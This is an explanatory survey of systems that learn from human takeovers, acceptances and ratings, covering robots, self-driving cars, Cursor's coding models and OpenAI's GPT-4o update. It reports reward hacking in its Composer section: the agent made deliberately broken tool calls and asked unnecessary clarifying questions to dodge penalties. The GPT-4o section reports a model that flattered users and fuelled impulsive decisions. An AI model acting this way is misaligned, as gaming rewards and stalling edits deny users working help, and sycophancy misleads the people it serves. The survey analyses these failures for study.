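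The evidence on fatigue is mixed. Thomaz and colleagues expected people to give less feedback as the session went on, but they gave more once they saw that it was helping. Bignold and colleagues review earlier research in which people became bored and frustrated when a learning system kept asking them questions, and some reported losing track of what they were teaching. The students who trained cars with Proxy Value Propagation reported little stress, but there were only five of them and training took about an hour. People who supervise a robot for several days could be much less careful with their corrections by the end.

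## Deployed systems that learn from corrections and user signals

People who supervise a deployed robot have to rescue it when it fails, whether or not anyone is collecting training data, so their takeovers cost the developer little extra. The same is true when people accept, edit or complain about the output of a coding assistant or chatbot. But these people are trying to get a job done, so the developer has to decide how to turn their behaviour into a training signal.

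### Sirius

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called Sirius. The robot starts with a policy trained on a small number of demonstrations. An operator watches it work and takes over whenever it is doing badly or is about to, so every job gets finished. Meanwhile, a computer trains the next policy on all the data collected so far, and the robot uses that policy in the next round.

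Most of this data shows the robot acting alone. A policy that imitated all of it would also copy the mistakes that led to takeovers, so Sirius sorts the steps into four groups and changes how much each group counts. Takeovers make up half of the training data, however rare they were. The last 15 robot actions before each takeover count for nothing. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other actions fill the rest. Each step's weight is its group's new share divided by its old one, as in this made-up example:

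| Kind of step | Share of the data | Share in training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Takeover | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Last 15 actions before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

Sirius ignores the fifteen actions before a human takeover, which last about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time. RLIF instead penalises the last action before a takeover. Ignoring actions is safer because a badly timed takeover then removes only a few good examples from the training data. But Sirius still imitates any mistake made more than two seconds before the takeover.

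The team tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods. After three rounds, its success rate was 8% higher than the best earlier methods' in simulation and 27% higher on the real robot. The operator controlled a smaller share of the steps each round. In simulation, the researchers limited the memory to 500 attempts and discarded those with the fewest takeovers first. The policy did at least as well as with all the data, and training reached 90% success twice as fast. No other rule for discarding attempts gave this result, which suggests the attempts with many takeovers were the most informative.

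Liu and colleagues also turned the same takeovers into rewards for a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which did worse than Sirius. One explanation is that the operator rescued every attempt, so the algorithm had no complete failures to learn from. The reward was 1 for success, 0.25 for each step under human control and −0.25 for each step just before a takeover. It also has the familiar flaw of rewarding human control. Ignoring discounting, a 30-step takeover adds 7.5 to the total, while the 15 steps before it subtract only 3.75. A success-only reward did even worse, but neither result is much evidence of how a well-designed reward would have done.

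Sirius was built for deployment, but it was tested on laboratory versions of industrial tasks, with a single operator who had to watch the robot constantly. *ARMADA* (2025) adds automatic failure detection so that people can supervise several robots at once. Over two rounds of retraining, ARMADA's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. Part of the difference may come from ARMADA's higher starting rate, which left more room for improvement.

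### Disengagements in self-driving cars

When a safety driver takes over from a self-driving car, engineers call it a disengagement. As with any other takeover, they can train the driving system to imitate the driver's recovery or penalise its actions just before the driver stepped in. Both methods miss failures that the driver didn't notice in time.

Suppose a car makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 km and the driver takes over in response to 60 of them. The other 40 might include passing a cyclist too closely without consequence. If training removes 50 of the mistakes that the driver noticed, disengagements fall by 83%, from 60 to 10, but mistakes fall only by half. A driver who has come to trust the car may also take over less often, which lowers the number of disengagements even if the driving hasn't improved. A nervous driver raises the number by taking over when the car was about to brake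 anyway. Engineers can replay the scene in a simulator to estimate what the car would have done, but a replay doesn't reveal the mistakes that nobody flagged.

A developer who uses disengagements both to train the car and to measure its progress needs a separate measure, such as collisions or a review of randomly chosen stretches of driving, to detect this problem.

### π∗0.6: corrections and a learned value function

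The robotics company Physical Intelligence combines corrections with a task reward. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a pair of robot arms. It first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks. Then it practises one task at a time, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure.

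The reward is −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. A second network learns to predict the return $V$ from the camera images. In an attempt that will succeed, this is minus the number of steps left. The system uses these predictions to judge each stretch of $N$ steps by its *advantage*:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(s_{t+N}) - V(s_t)$$

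Suppose the robot is making espresso and the network predicts that it needs 400 more steps. If the prediction 50 steps later is 350, the advantage is −50 − 350 + 400 = 0, because the robot has progressed at the usual speed. If the prediction is 320, the advantage is +30. If the robot has fumbled the coffee holder and the prediction is 600, the advantage is −250. Every movement therefore gets an intermediate reward, although each attempt has only a single label at the end. Potential-based shaping produces the same sum when the value function is the potential and there is no discounting.

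The policy learns from this reward indirectly, through labels. The system adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the policy's input, depending on whether the advantage is above a threshold for the task. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded movements, good and bad, given their labels. When the robot is working, the label is always positive. This should limit over-optimisation, because the policy imitates movements that a robot or a person has made rather than searching freely for whatever the value function scores highly.

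The system applies a simpler rule to corrections, labelling an expert's movements during a takeover as positive whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues recognise that this is imperfect, because taking over disrupts the task and even experts don't correct consistently. The rule would even give a positive label to the kind of takeover in the *Q-OIL* study that left the robot further from its goal. Amin and colleagues therefore rely on corrections to fix large mistakes and help with exploration, and on practice to improve finer qualities such as speed.

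Practice more than doubled the number of espressos and varied laundry items that the robot completed per hour, and roughly halved its failure rate on them. It succeeded in over 90% of attempts on every task except varied laundry. But some of the improvement needed no corrections at all:

| Task | Data in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 unassisted attempts | 50% more items per hour |
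| Folding a T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 unassisted attempts | 97% success |
| Assembling boxes | 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with takeovers | Output fell after the first round, then doubled |

In a later version of the paper, Amin and colleagues trained the robot on the T-shirts-and-shorts task without unassisted practice, and it did worse. They found that whether practice or corrections helped more depended on the task, and that using both was generally best. However, they say the practice rounds for the T-shirts-and-shorts task included no corrections, so the test is better evidence for practice than for combining the two. Each round of training also took about 200 GPU-hours on average, in addition to the work of labelling attempts and resetting the scene.

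Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* page (2025) shows the robot making espresso from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., folding 50 unfamiliar items in a new home and assembling 59 boxes for chocolates in a factory. Unlike short test trials, these runs show that the robot can work for hours outside a laboratory. They can't show how often a working day goes wrong or how much the corrections contributed, because the company chose which runs to show and no robot with different training did the same work for comparison.

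Physical Intelligence trained a laundry model with and without data from Weave, one of its partners, in the pre-training. With the data, people had to intervene half as often per load, and repeated missed grasps fell by 42%. This shows the value of relevant data in general, but it doesn't show how much corrections in particular help.

### What followed in 2026

Physical Intelligence published two successors in spring 2026. The first, *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues), freezes the large model and trains a small network to adjust its movements. A supervisor marks each attempt as a success (1) or a failure (0) and can also take over. After a few minutes to a few hours of practice, robots were up to three times faster on the hardest parts of tasks such as fastening a zip tie. On a difficult screw-insertion task, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%.

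The other successor, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), is a single general model trained on a mixture of data that included π∗0.6's practice attempts, human takeovers and failures. People scored the quality of attempts from 1 to 5 and marked mistakes. During training, the model received these labels and the attempt's length as part of its instructions. When the robot is working, the instructions specify a quality of 5, no mistakes and a fast attempt.

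Without further training on any single task, π0.7 performed about as well as the specialised π∗0.6 models and completed more boxes and varied laundry per hour. Versions trained without the labels, or without any of the robots' own attempts, did worse on all the π∗0.6 tasks. Here human evaluation helps the model distinguish good data from bad, and no algorithm is used to maximise the score.

### Acceptance as a reward

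A takeover includes a better action, but a programmer who ignores a suggestion shows only that it was unwelcome. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on this kind of evaluative feedback. Its Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, predicting a programmer's next edit and sometimes displaying it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

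$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model mainly learned to leave out suggestions that people didn't want.

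Acceptance is still a proxy for usefulness. Under the simplified reward, a closing bracket with a 95% chance of acceptance is worth 0.70, while a whole function with a 40% chance is worth 0.15, even though the function might save far more time. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion, which should reduce this problem. A programmer may also accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later.

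### Edits and complaints in Composer

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, makes larger changes and runs commands. Its users often correct it by rewriting its code or explaining what it did wrong. But *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes turning users' responses into rewards. A reward can record that a user was dissatisfied, but not what the user wanted instead. The research method that learns word by word from a user's next message keeps more of this information.

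Each training cycle takes about five hours. It collects billions of tokens from use of the current model, updates the model and runs automated tests for regressions. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards:

- **Broken tool calls.** Cursor originally discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. An honest attempt at a hard task could earn a negative reward, but an attempt with a broken call disappeared from the data. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples.
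- **Unnecessary questions.** Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, so Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too much, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The engineers noticed this in their monitoring and changed the reward.

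Both tricks resemble the lander that avoided stops by staying in the air.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in real use, because users who need working code will complain, and their complaints serve as bug reports. This applies only to hacks that someone notices. The comparison between versions has a control group, but its two measures of user response are close to the signals that Composer trains on, so a hack that also improved those measures would count as progress. The test compared new versions with old ones, so it doesn't show whether users' written corrections would have taught the agent more than the scores did.

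### Approval in the April 2025 GPT-4o update

OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, against a control group. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

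OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A small example shows how this can happen without any change to the main signal itself. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

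$$\text{honest: } 0.8 - 0.3w \qquad\qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6 + 0.3w$$

Training favours the honest answer when $w$ is below one third and the flattering answer when $w$ is above it, even though the ratings from each signal stay the same.

OpenAI's usual checks didn't prevent the release of a sycophantic version of GPT‑4o. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, as expected after training on user approval. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the results from users were positive. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

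This case is good evidence that a signal can pass a user test and still cause harm at scale. It is weaker evidence about the ratings themselves, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment is that each change may have played a part. The case also can't show how often approval misleads training. Users had already seen the flattery, whereas problems that testers catch before release may never become public. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user tests look good.
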